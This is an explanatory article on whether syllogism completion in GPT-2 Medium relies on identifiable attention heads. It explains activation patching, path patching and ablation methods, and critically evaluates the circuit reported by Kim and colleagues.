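# Whether syllogistic inference in language models depends on identifiable internal components

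## Syllogisms, transformers and what the question asks

Language models can often finish a syllogism such as "All men are humans, all humans are mortal, therefore all men are ...". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained neural networks by breaking down their computation, have asked whether this ability depends on particular components that can be identified and tested. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) gives the best-known answer, which is that GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, needs a limited set of its attention heads to complete syllogisms whose terms are letters. On their account, these heads work largely by lowering the score of the term that the two premises share, so that the correct term scores higher.

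### Terms, mood and figure

The theory of the syllogism goes back to Aristotle, who defined a deduction as speech in which, once certain things have been supposed, something different "results of necessity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Logic* explains this in modern terms as meaning that the conclusion cannot be false while the premises are true. Logicians now call such an argument valid.

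A syllogism relates three terms. The subject term (s) and the predicate term (p) appear in the conclusion. The middle term (m) links the two premises by appearing in both, but is absent from the conclusion. In the argument about men, s is "men", m is "humans" and p is "mortal". Each of the three statements takes one of four forms, which logicians label with vowels.

| Letter | Statement | What has to be the case |
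|---|---|---|
| A | All s are p | Every member of s belongs to p |
| E | No s are p | Nothing belongs to both |
| I | Some s are p | At least one thing belongs to both |
| O | Some s are not p | At least one member of s lies outside p |

The letters of the two premises and the conclusion, taken in order, are the argument's mood. Its figure is the placing of the middle term. In the first figure, m is the subject of the premise that contains p and the predicate of the premise that contains s. Three A statements in the first figure make the form AAA-1, which has the medieval mnemonic name Barbara, for its three a's:

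> All s are m. All m are p. Therefore, all s are p.

Textbooks usually put the premise containing p first. Kim and colleagues put it second, so that the terms run from s through m to p. The order does not affect validity, but it may well affect a model that processes text from left to right.

Barbara is valid because of what "all" means. Any member of s belongs to m by the first premise, and everything in m belongs to p by the second, so every member of s belongs to p. In set notation, s ⊆ m and m ⊆ p imply s ⊆ p. The argument doesn't depend on what the terms mean, so letters or nonsense words work as well as "men" and "mortal". Aristotle called Barbara a "perfect" deduction, meaning that nothing needs to be added to show that the conclusion follows, and he used the perfect deductions to prove the less obvious forms.

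Each of a syllogism's three statements can be one of four kinds, and its terms can be arranged in four figures, so there are 256 possible forms. Only 24 are valid, and nine of those need the extra assumption that some term has members. For instance, "All m are s" and "All m are p" imply that some s are p only if at least one m exists. Aristotle in effect took this for granted. Kim and colleagues later tested the heads they had found for Barbara on the other fifteen valid forms.

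Validity is easy to confuse with truth. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) gives two examples. "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk" is valid, but its false first premise leads to a false conclusion. "All flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true. Aristotle showed that a form was invalid by finding other terms that make the premises true and the conclusion false. Applied here, his method gives "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, therefore mice are insects."

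### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The unfinished argument "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" has fifteen tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

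Every layer adds something to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: the stream computes nothing itself, but all the layers read from it and write to it. For token position *i* and layer *l*, leaving out some technical details, the update is

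$$r_i^{l} = r_i^{l-1} + A_i^{l} + M_i^{l}$$

where *r* is the residual stream, *A* is what the layer's attention heads add and *M* is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, reads from them in proportion to the weights, and writes the result into the residual stream at that position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads is separate from what it writes. At the final "are", one head might put most of its weight on C and write something that raises C's score, while another might put its weight on B and write something that lowers B's score. Because a head cannot read from later tokens, no position before the C of the second premise can hold the content of both premises.

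The heads of one layer run in parallel, and the model adds their outputs together. An experimenter can therefore remove one head's contribution and leave the others in place. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers with 16 heads each, 384 in all. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, so 11.10 is head 10 of layer 11.

An MLP works on each position separately. Studies of circuits (a circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers propose as the part that performs a task) have often concentrated on attention heads and left the MLPs running. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the smaller model GPT-2 small picks out the right name in a sentence, and described a circuit made entirely of heads. But the model could no longer do the task with every MLP after the first layer disabled, so the circuit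 omits components that the task needs.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Completing a conclusion and judging an argument

Researchers have set models two different tasks under the name of syllogistic reasoning. In the completion task, which Kim and colleagues used, the model receives the two premises and a conclusion that lacks its last word:

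> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The right continuation is C, the predicate term. The tempting wrong one is B, since the words "All A are B" have already occurred and a model that merely repeated them would produce B again. Kim and colleagues counted an answer as correct when the model gave p a higher probability than m. To measure by how much, they used the logit difference:

$$\delta(p, m) = \text{logit}(p) - \text{logit}(m)$$

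In the example, this is the score of C minus the score of B. If C scored 14 and B scored 12, the difference would be 2, and C would be about 7.4 (e²) times as probable as B. Zero means C and B are equally probable, and a negative value means B is more probable.

The measure is continuous, so it registers an intervention that weakens the right answer even if that answer still scores higher than the wrong one. But it ignores every token except the two it compares. Wang and colleagues reported an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on their name task, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, yet the right name had an average probability of only 49%. Likewise, a positive score on the letter syllogism shows that the model gave C a higher probability than B, but not that C was its most likely next word.

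In the judging task, the model sees a whole argument and classifies it as valid or invalid. Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, 76 valid and 84 invalid, and asked for one word, "correct" or "incorrect". They recorded separately whether each conclusion was believable. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a current competition that also sorts arguments by validity and plausibility, and lowers a system's score if plausibility affects its verdicts. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) has the same models judge validity and plausibility as separate tasks.

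These tasks make different demands. A completion prompt built on a valid form always has a right answer in the premises, so a component that copies the right letter can supply it. The model never has to detect that no conclusion follows. A verdict of "incorrect" applies to the whole argument, so copying one of its terms will not produce it. But completion suits a model like GPT-2 Medium, which was trained to continue text, not to follow instructions. Heads that matter for completion may have little to do with judging, so any transfer between the tasks needs to be tested.

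### Four claims in one question

To say that syllogistic inference depends on identifiable components is to make at least four claims:

1. There are components that researchers can pick out, a limited set whose activity affects the answer.
2. The model needs them, in that removing them damages its performance while the rest of the model stays intact.
3. They carry inference, and not some cheaper regularity in the text that happens to give the same answers.
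4. They serve other forms of reasoning too.

Ablation roughly means removing heads and checking whether the logit difference falls. A fall can support the claims that the components exist and that the model needs them. It leaves open what the components compute, and the letter syllogism shows how large that uncertainty is.

In the name task of Wang and colleagues, a model completes sentences such as "After Alice and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", where the next word should be "Alice". They argued that GPT-2 small does this by finding the names, discarding any that occur twice and outputting the one that remains. Applied to the letters of the unfinished syllogism, the same procedure returns C, the logically correct answer, because A and B each occur twice and C occurs once. It doesn't use the word "all". It also returns C for "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", an invalid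 argument of the same form as the one about roses. A model that used this rule would contain heads that researchers could locate, and removing them would ruin its score on Barbara, even though the model was not making inferences. Adding an irrelevant premise such as "All D are E" would help to distinguish this rule from inference, because C, D and E would then each occur once and the rule would no longer single out C.

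*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models (models trained only to predict text), argues this point. It uses the name-finding circuit and induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what came after it, to explain how a base model could produce valid or invalid conclusions as by-products of predicting plausible text.

*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a transformer that relied on an identifiable component but failed at transitive inference, the step from "A outranks B" and "B outranks C" to "A outranks C". The model performed perfectly on its training problems, and the researchers suspected that it was matching and copying. When they removed the heads of its second layer one at a time, removing one particular head badly damaged its predictions, while removing any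 other had little effect. Shortcuts of this general kind are not rare. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, includes models that did arithmetic as though the order of the numbers never mattered, which would make 5 − 3 the same as 3 − 5.

A mechanism that detects the repeated term and suppresses it does part of what a correct solution requires, because the middle term of a syllogism is by definition the one that both premises contain and the conclusion lacks. What more is required depends partly on what counts as inference, but a reasonable minimum is sensitivity to the quantifiers and to the arrangement of the terms, since validity depends on both. Kim and colleagues describe their circuit as a kind of internal error correction and say that it differs from the way a human expert would apply abstract rules.

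The claim about other forms of reasoning also needs care, because it is fairly easy to find the same head at work in two tasks. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, had already studied GPT-2 Medium on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 32. Seven of the heads they found (5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2, 9.9, 11.1 and 14.14) are also on Kim and colleagues' list for syllogisms. Completing a date requires no syllogism, so these heads more likely match repeated patterns and copy tokens wherever that helps. Such reuse makes a head look general, but it also makes it less likely that the head does anything specific to deduction.

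*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that circuit studies establish which components one model needs for one task, but reveal little about strategies that might carry over to other models and other logical structures. Even heads that perform a genuine inference with "all" might contribute nothing to an argument with "no" or "some ... not".

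## How interventions show that a component is needed

Researchers can record which tokens a head attends to and how active a neuron is without interfering with the model. They can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors. None of these observations shows that the model uses what the researchers have found.

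A head that attends mostly to C in the unfinished letter syllogism might raise C's score, lower it or have no effect on it, because where a head reads is separate from what it writes. In the name task, Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that attend to the right name and raise its score, and others that attend to names in the same way but lower their scores, so the attention pattern alone would not distinguish them. Strong activity can also be misleading. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer. A method that looks for large differences in activity will tend to pick out these neurons whether or not they are involved in the task.

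Probes have a similar weakness. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only how much information a vector holds about a concept. The letters of a syllogism are all in the prompt, so a good enough probe could probably work out from a middle layer that the premises share a term, even if no later part of the model used that fact. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) cites work in which probes recovered linguistic properties that the model's training task did not require. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) says that early work largely assumed the model uses whatever the probe finds.

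Amnesic probing erases a property from one of the model's internal vectors and checks whether the model's output changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this intervention can leave part of the property behind or damage other properties. Most work on circuits intervenes on components instead.

### Components as mediators

The reasoning behind these interventions comes from causal mediation analysis, which *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied to language models. The paper first gives the example of a drug that treats a disease but also causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin. The aspirin, called the mediator, has its own effect on the disease, so the drug's total effect has a direct and an indirect part. To find the direct effect, one would give the drug but hold aspirin at the amount the patient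 would have taken without the drug. To find the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug but give the aspirin that the drug would have led the patient to take.

In a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or head corresponds to the aspirin. Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" (3.1%) and "she" (22.4%), a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1, and this rise is the total effect of the change. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set that neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man", so any rise in the ratio is due to that neuron.

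A researcher can run the same model on the same sentence with and without an intervention and compare the results directly. On a related set of sentences, Vig and colleagues found that intervening on 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. An untrained copy of the model did not show the same concentration, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

### Activation patching, step by step

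Activation patching applies this idea to one component at a time. It needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way and lead to different answers. For the letter syllogism, a researcher could change the B of the second premise to D, which breaks the link between the premises:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the researcher saves the activity of every head.
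2. In the corrupted run, it reads "All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are".
3. In the patched run, it reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one head's output with the output saved from the clean run.

Suppose that the logit difference, C's score minus B's, is +2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and +0.5 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the result as follows:

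$$S = \frac{\delta_{\text{patched}} - \delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\delta_{\text{clean}} - \delta_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{0.5 - (-1)}{2 - (-1)} = 0.5$$

Patching this one head restored half of what the corruption removed. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. A negative score means the head's clean output pushed the model further towards B. The researcher repeats the third step for each head (384 in GPT-2 Medium) and looks for the few with large scores.

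A patch can get a positive score without restoring the computation. If it only disrupted the model, so that C and B received equal logits, the logit difference would rise from −1 to 0 and the head would score 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore recommend also checking the two logits separately. They still prefer the logit difference to probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

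### Restoring and breaking

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting corrupted activity into a clean run to see whether the model still gives the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call restoring clean activity in a corrupted run denoising. Denoising shows whether a component's clean activity is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising shows whether that activity is necessary to maintain it.

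The two interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. For example, two heads, X and Y, might feed a later component. In the AND case, the later component needs correct input from both heads, and in the OR case, correct input from either is enough.

| | Restore X alone in a corrupted run | Break X alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | No recovery, because Y is still corrupted | The right answer is lost |
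| OR | Full recovery | No loss, because Y still works |

The same holds for Y. A researcher who only restored heads one at a time would miss both X and Y in the AND case, and one who only broke heads one at a time would miss both in the OR case. Real transformers contain both arrangements. An AND can arise when one head depends on another, and an OR can arise when two heads do the same job or when a backup head takes over from a damaged one.

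*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised single-block model, that neither the effect of patching a component in nor the effect of removing it limits the other without further assumptions. If several components each carry enough of a signal to flip the output, patching in any one of them will flip it, but removing any one may leave the output unchanged.

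"Sufficient" also has a narrow meaning in denoising. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". In an ordinary run, the head and both words are necessary. But if the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings "Prize" back, because that activation already contains the results of the earlier processing. A high denoising score for a late head therefore shows that the relevant information passes through that head, but not where the model computed it.

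### What to put in a removed component's place

Ablating a head means replacing its output with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. Zero is the simplest choice but not a neutral one, because later layers may rely on the head's usual output as a kind of constant background. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Hanna and colleagues add that activations are seldom zero, so performance may fall because the value is unnatural rather than because the head's contribution is missing.

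Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes what varies across the prompts and keeps what stays the same, so the choice of prompts matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names. In their task sentences one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those would have preserved the signal that a name is repeated, which was part of what they wanted to remove.

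The same problem could arise with syllogisms. Every letter prompt in the form Barbara repeats the middle term and has "all" in the same places. Replacing a head's output with its average over such prompts would remove information about which letters occurred, but it would keep any signal common to all the prompts, even one that marked the argument as valid. A head that produced only that signal would look unnecessary.

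Counterfactual ablation, or resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt. This is the same operation as noising. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument for it, which is that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activity it could really have. The substituted value is one the head does produce, though it may not fit with the rest of the run. The method removes only what differs between the two prompts, so the experimenter has to choose the second prompt with care.

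### Path patching

Patching a head affects everything later in the model. If head X matters only because head Y uses X's output, patching X can have the same effect as patching a head that affects the model's output directly. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. They take X's output from a run on a different input and send it only to one chosen receiver, such as the final logits or a particular later head. The other heads in between keep their original activations, and the layers after the receiver run normally.

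They used the method to work backwards through GPT-2 small. With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. They then made those heads the receivers and found four earlier heads that influence where those late heads attend. Here, "direct" means that the influence does not pass through another attention head, though it may pass through MLPs. Vig and colleagues instead use "direct effect" for the part of an input's effect that bypasses the mediator.

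In Kim and colleagues' ordinary patching, a positive score means that a head helps the model. When they patch paths, they insert corrupted activity, so a helpful head has a negative score instead.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to whole sets of paths. The researcher lists the paths that are supposed to matter, gives all the others a different input, and measures how much the output changes. They tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In this explanation, one head records what the previous token was, and a second head uses that record to find what came next. On a scale where 0% is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing, the standard explanation accounted for 28.2% of their effect. The figure rose to 48.6% when the researchers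 added paths for information that other first-layer heads pass on, which the standard explanation had left out.

### Testing a whole circuit

A list of high-scoring heads is only a proposed circuit. Kim and colleagues call a circuit necessary if ablating only its heads lowers performance, and sufficient if ablating all the other heads does not. They ablate only attention heads, so "sufficient" means sufficient with every MLP still running.

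The necessity and sufficiency tests are both cumulative and use mean ablation. The necessity test starts with the full model and removes the circuit's heads in steps, from the last layers towards the first, with the average logit difference recorded at each step. The sufficiency test starts with the heads ablated and restores the circuit's heads from the first layers towards the last. If the circuit is right, the logit difference should fall in the first test and rise to the intact model's level in the second.

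The end point of each curve tests the circuit as a whole, but the height of a step does not measure how much one head matters, because it can depend on the order in which heads are removed. Suppose an early head acts only through a later one, and removing the later head lowers the logit difference from 2 to 0.8. Removing the early head next will change nothing, because it no longer has a route to the output, although removing it first might have caused the same fall.

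Hanna and colleagues measure sufficiency with a score they call faithfulness, which has the same form as the patching score:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

Here *m* is the performance of the intact model, *m*<sub>∅</sub> its performance when everything is corrupted, and *m*<sub>C</sub> its performance when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. They look for the smallest circuit that reaches 0.85. A score above 1 means that the circuit has left out components that work against the right answer.

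Wang and colleagues also require a circuit to be complete, meaning that it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal, meaning that it contains no others. Completeness does not follow from necessity and sufficiency. In the OR case, a circuit with X but without Y could pass a sufficiency test while leaving out half of the mechanism. Their own circuit of 26 heads failed their most demanding test.

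Other published circuits have also had mixed results. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six circuits for three ideal properties: the circuit performs as well as the model, removing it leaves nothing relevant to the task, and it has no superfluous connections. The two circuits that had been built into their models by hand had all three. The other four had been discovered in trained models. Of these, the induction circuit had the second and third properties, and a circuit for completing Python documentation had the third. The circuits for the name task and the later-year task in GPT-2 small had none, and about half of the connections in the later-year circuit could be removed without any loss of faithfulness.

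### What makes a test convincing

Under the definition of necessity that Kim and colleagues use, any fall in performance counts. A fall in the logit difference from 2 to 1.9 would qualify, although it lowers the odds of C over B only from about 7.4 to 1 to about 6.7 to 1. A fall from 2 to −0.5 would make the wrong answer, B, more likely than C. A claim of necessity should therefore include the size of the effect and ideally its spread across prompts, since the average can fall even when some prompts show no effect.

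Removing any twenty heads from a model may well damage it, so the size of the damage means little without a comparison. Shi and colleagues therefore compared each discovered circuit with 100 random circuits of the same size. When they drew the random circuits from outside the discovered one, removing the discovered circuit did significantly more damage in all four cases. When they drew them from the whole model, the difference was no longer significant for the Python documentation circuit. For the name and later-year circuits, removing the circuit moved the model further from its normal behaviour than removing the entire model did, but only when they used counterfactual values rather than zero ablation. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to establish its quality. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a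 vision model, likewise warns that results depend on the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution, which researchers often leave implicit.

If a researcher scores 384 heads and keeps the best ones, some may have scored well by luck. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) controls for this by patching random vectors into every head, ranking the heads by how well the random vectors worked, and then patching the top heads together. A real effect should clearly exceed what this procedure achieves with random vectors.

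Researchers also need to test the model on an unrelated task, to check that the damage is selective. Hanna and colleagues criticise an earlier claim to have found a "core linguistic region" in language models because nobody had checked whether removing it harmed language in particular or the model's abilities in general. For a syllogism circuit, the control could be a factual prompt such as "The capital of France is" or, as a harder test, a prompt that repeats letters in a similar pattern but contains no argument. If removing the circuit's heads also ruined performance on the repetition prompt, the heads would more likely support repetition than inference.

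Finally, the test should use prompts that played no part in finding the circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the set of prompts as part of the definition of the behaviour, because an explanation that is accurate on one set generally does not transfer to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit for the name task in GPT-2, found automatically on sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. Since 0.07 is already very poor, this is stronger evidence about that automatic method than about circuits in general, but it shows how far a score can move after a modest change in wording. Changing only the letters in a template is a weak test of a syllogism circuit, and changing the wording or adding a premise would be a stronger one.

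*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

### The corruption decides what the search can find

Patching detects only components whose activity differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt, so it misses components that do the same thing in both runs, however much the model depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". If the other prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds components that process the landmark, whereas an Italian translation reveals components that respond to the language.

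Two ways of corrupting the same word can identify different heads. Zhang and Nanda repeated the search for the name circuit in GPT-2 small, once by replacing a name with another and once by adding random noise to that name's vector. They scored heads by the probability of the right answer. With the swap, they found one of the three main heads that copy names and neither of the two that detect duplicates. With noise, they found none of the three copying heads and one of the two duplicate-detecting heads. Noise also produced a negative score for a head that, according to Wang and colleagues' evidence, helps the model. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise takes the model outside the range of inputs it can handle, and they recommend swapping words.

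A researcher can use this sensitivity by designing a corruption for each step of a computation. *A Implies B*, a 2024 study of logic problems that consist of rules, facts and a question, swaps only the positions of the rules to test whether a head locates the relevant rule. To find the heads that depend on the question, it changes only the variable that the question asks about.

Kim and colleagues corrupted the letter syllogism in two ways, by breaking the link between the premises and by replacing every letter. Both corruptions leave the word "all" in place, so a head that responded only to the quantifier would behave the same in the clean and corrupted runs, and patching it would change nothing.

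## The attention heads found for one syllogism in GPT-2 Medium

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Syllogistic Reasoning in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, later retitled *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) first tested four sizes of GPT-2 on syllogism completion. They chose to look for the circuit in GPT-2 Medium, the second smallest, because accuracy rose by 439% from the smallest model to Medium, averaged over letter prompts and two sets of prompts with real words.

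GPT-2 Medium performs modestly on letter prompts in the form Barbara, giving C a higher score than B 67% of the time. Choosing randomly between the two would give 50%, and always repeating the first premise would give 0%. An account of the circuit therefore has to explain an average tendency towards C in a model that prefers B on about a third of the prompts.

The researchers used 90 letter prompts, each 15 tokens long. They drew three letters at random and put them into the syllogism in all six possible orders, so the prompts come from 15 sets of letters. Swapping B and C in the usual example gives "All A are C. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where B is the right answer. A fixed bias towards the letter C would raise the logit difference on the usual example and lower it on the swapped one, so it should roughly cancel out in the average.

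The score compares C with B, but both complete a valid conclusion. "All A are B" also follows from the premises, and is wrong only in that it restates the first one. A positive logit difference means that the model gives C, which completes the new conclusion, a higher logit than B. It doesn't show that the model can distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones.

### What each corruption isolates

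In the middle-term corruption, Kim and colleagues replace the second B with a letter that occurs nowhere else in the prompt:

> All A are B. All D are C. Therefore, all A are

The premises no longer connect, so B still follows but C does not. The researchers expected heads whose clean activity restores C's lead to be responsible for the transitive step from A through B to C.

Only the seventh token differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt. Since no position can read from later ones, everything the model computes at the first six positions is identical in both runs, and patching there changes nothing. This makes the search precise, but the middle-term corruption will largely miss some heads. For example, a head that copies the first B straight to the end of the prompt copies the same letter from the same position in both runs.

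The all-term corruption replaces every letter and leaves the form alone:

> All E are F. All F are G. Therefore, all E are

The researchers still measure the logit of C minus the logit of B, although the corrupted prompt contains neither letter. Patching in the clean output of a head that carries C raises this difference, and patching in the output of a head that carries B lowers it. A head that signals only that some letter has recurred has the same output in both runs, so patching it has no effect. The researchers can therefore use the all-term corruption to find heads that carry particular letters, and the middle-term corruption to find heads that respond to the connection between the premises.

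The middle-term corruption changes B to D, which breaks the logical link but also removes the repetition of B. A head that responds to any repeated letter will therefore get a high score even if it has nothing to do with inference.

### One prompt through the model

Kim and colleagues divide the mechanism into four phases. For the prompt "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", the phases look like this:

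| Phase | Heads | Position where they act | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long induction | 9.9, 11.1, 12.1 | Final "are" | Copy B from the first premise |
| Duplication | 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2 | Second B | Register that B has occurred before |
| Suppression | 11.10 | C | Lowers B |
| Mover | 14.14, 15.14, 18.12 | Final "are" | Copy C |
| Mover | 19.1 | Final "are" | Lowers B |

One sentence in the paper gives the second B-copying head as 11.11. But the lists of movers in the main text and the appendix both have 11.1, so 11.11 is almost certainly an error.

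The phases describe competing influences on the answer, and their order does not match the order of the layers. The duplication heads are in layers 5 to 7, before the heads that copy B. Head 11.10 runs in parallel with head 11.1 in the same layer.

**Repeating the first premise.** Before the final "are", that word has occurred twice, followed once by B and once by C, so matching "are" alone would not favor B. The pair "A are" has occurred only once before, in the first premise, where B came next. Heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 attend strongly to this B from the final position. Kim and colleagues therefore compare them to induction heads that match two tokens instead of one, and they mention 8.1 as one of the earlier heads that supply the information about the preceding token.

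The researchers also patch the residual stream, restoring the whole running vector at one position and one layer to see where the relevant information is at each depth. Under the all-term corruption, restoring the vector at the final position pushes the score towards B from about layer 10, then starts to push it towards C from about layer 14. This fits the account that the model first leans towards repeating the premise and then shifts towards C.

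At the second B, the four induction heads attend to the full stop right after the first B. Earlier heads write into each position a record of the token before it, so the vector at the full stop probably contains information about B. By reading that vector, the induction heads can bring information about the first B to the second and mark that B has recurred.

The evidence for this phase comes from path patching, in which the researchers sent corrupted activity from one earlier head at a time to head 11.10. These four heads stood out, and inspecting their attention by hand showed the induction pattern. The researchers rely more on inference about what the heads read from the full stop, which they describe as "likely" related to the first B.

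Several experiments suggest that head 11.10 suppresses B. Under the middle-term corruption, heads 11.10 and 19.1 have clearly positive patching scores. Residual-stream patching shows information moving from the position of the second B to that of C at around the layer containing 11.10. From C, head 11.10 also attends to the second B more than to any other token, with an average weight of 0.15 and a spread of 0.07. This preference is mild, since attention divided evenly among the nine tokens up to and including C would give each a weight of about 0.11.

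To find out what 11.10 writes when it attends to a letter, the researchers used the logit lens, a method that translates a model's internal vectors into scores for words. They applied it to the head's weights instead of to a particular run:

$$W_E \, W_V \, W_O \, W_U$$

*W*<sub>E</sub> turns a token into its starting vector, *W*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub> determine what the head writes, and *W*<sub>U</sub> converts the result into logits. Their product is a table with a row for each token the head might attend to and a column for each token whose logit might change. For the 26 capital letters, the diagonal values are strongly negative, so attending to a letter such as B lowers that letter's logit.

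This is good evidence about what the head's weights tend to do, but weaker evidence about what happens in the actual prompt. The calculation uses the letters' starting vectors, which eleven layers have changed by the time they reach head 11.10, and it leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.

Head 11.10 writes at the position of C, the ninth token, but the model predicts the next word from the fifteenth. Lowering B at the ninth position can therefore affect the answer only if some later head moves the result to the fifteenth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this condition, writing that the mechanism becomes crucial "If later heads carry this information to the last token". They used path patching to trace the inputs to 11.10, but they report no such test of the connections from 11.10 to later heads. This route is plausible because three later heads read from the ninth position, but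 it is the least well supported part of the proposed mechanism.

**Carrying the answer to the end.** To find the heads that move letters to the final position, the researchers used the all-term corruption and patched the content that each head reads, one source position at a time. They then calculated

$$\text{PPD} = |S_p| - |S_{m_1} + S_{m_2}|$$

where *S*<sub>p</sub> is the patching score for content from C's position, and the other two scores are for content from the two B's. Suppose that restoring a head's content from C changes the score by 0.4 and restoring its content from each B changes it by −0.05. The PPD is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the positive value means that the head mainly moves information from C. Together with the head's overall patching score, this gives four types. A head can copy C, lower B, copy B or lower C.

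The researchers ignored the sign of each head's own score and kept only heads whose overall score was more than two standard deviations above the average for all 384 heads. Nine heads passed. Heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 copy C. Head 19.1 attends to the second B and to A, and favours C by suppressing its competitor. The other five (9.9, 11.1, 12.1, 17.2 and 23.10) favour B. No head of the fourth type passed.

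So most of the nine movers work against the answer the circuit is supposed to explain. Two of these opposing heads, 17.2 and 23.10, come after the layers in which the prediction begins to shift towards C, and 23.10 is in the model's last layer. The shift is therefore the net result of heads that continue to have opposing effects, rather than of one group taking over from another.

### Removing the heads and putting them back

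Fourteen heads, under 4% of the model's total, have named roles in this account. Kim and colleagues used the cumulative tests to check whether these heads are necessary and sufficient. They report a "consistent performance degradation" as they removed the heads and a full return to the original model's performance as they restored them.

They present both results as curves and don't state the size of the fall in the text. Another experiment, in which they replaced only the subject letter, helps limit how much the fall could matter. That replacement reduced the average logit difference by 0.00 to two decimal places, which they also describe as a drop of 0.35%. If the percentage refers to the clean logit difference, that difference can't be much more than 1.4, since 0.35% of anything larger would round to 0.01. A difference of 1.4 corresponds to average odds of about 4 to 1 for C over B. By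 comparison, GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the name task is 3.56. The syllogism circuit thus accounts for a fairly small lead, and losing the whole lead would leave the two letters equally likely.

The necessity result also applies to the circuit as a whole, not to each head in it. Five of the movers favour B, so removing any one of them should normally help C. If performance falls when the whole set is removed, losing the helpful heads has a larger effect than losing the harmful ones. Heads such as 9.9 and 12.1 therefore belong to the circuit without being necessary themselves.

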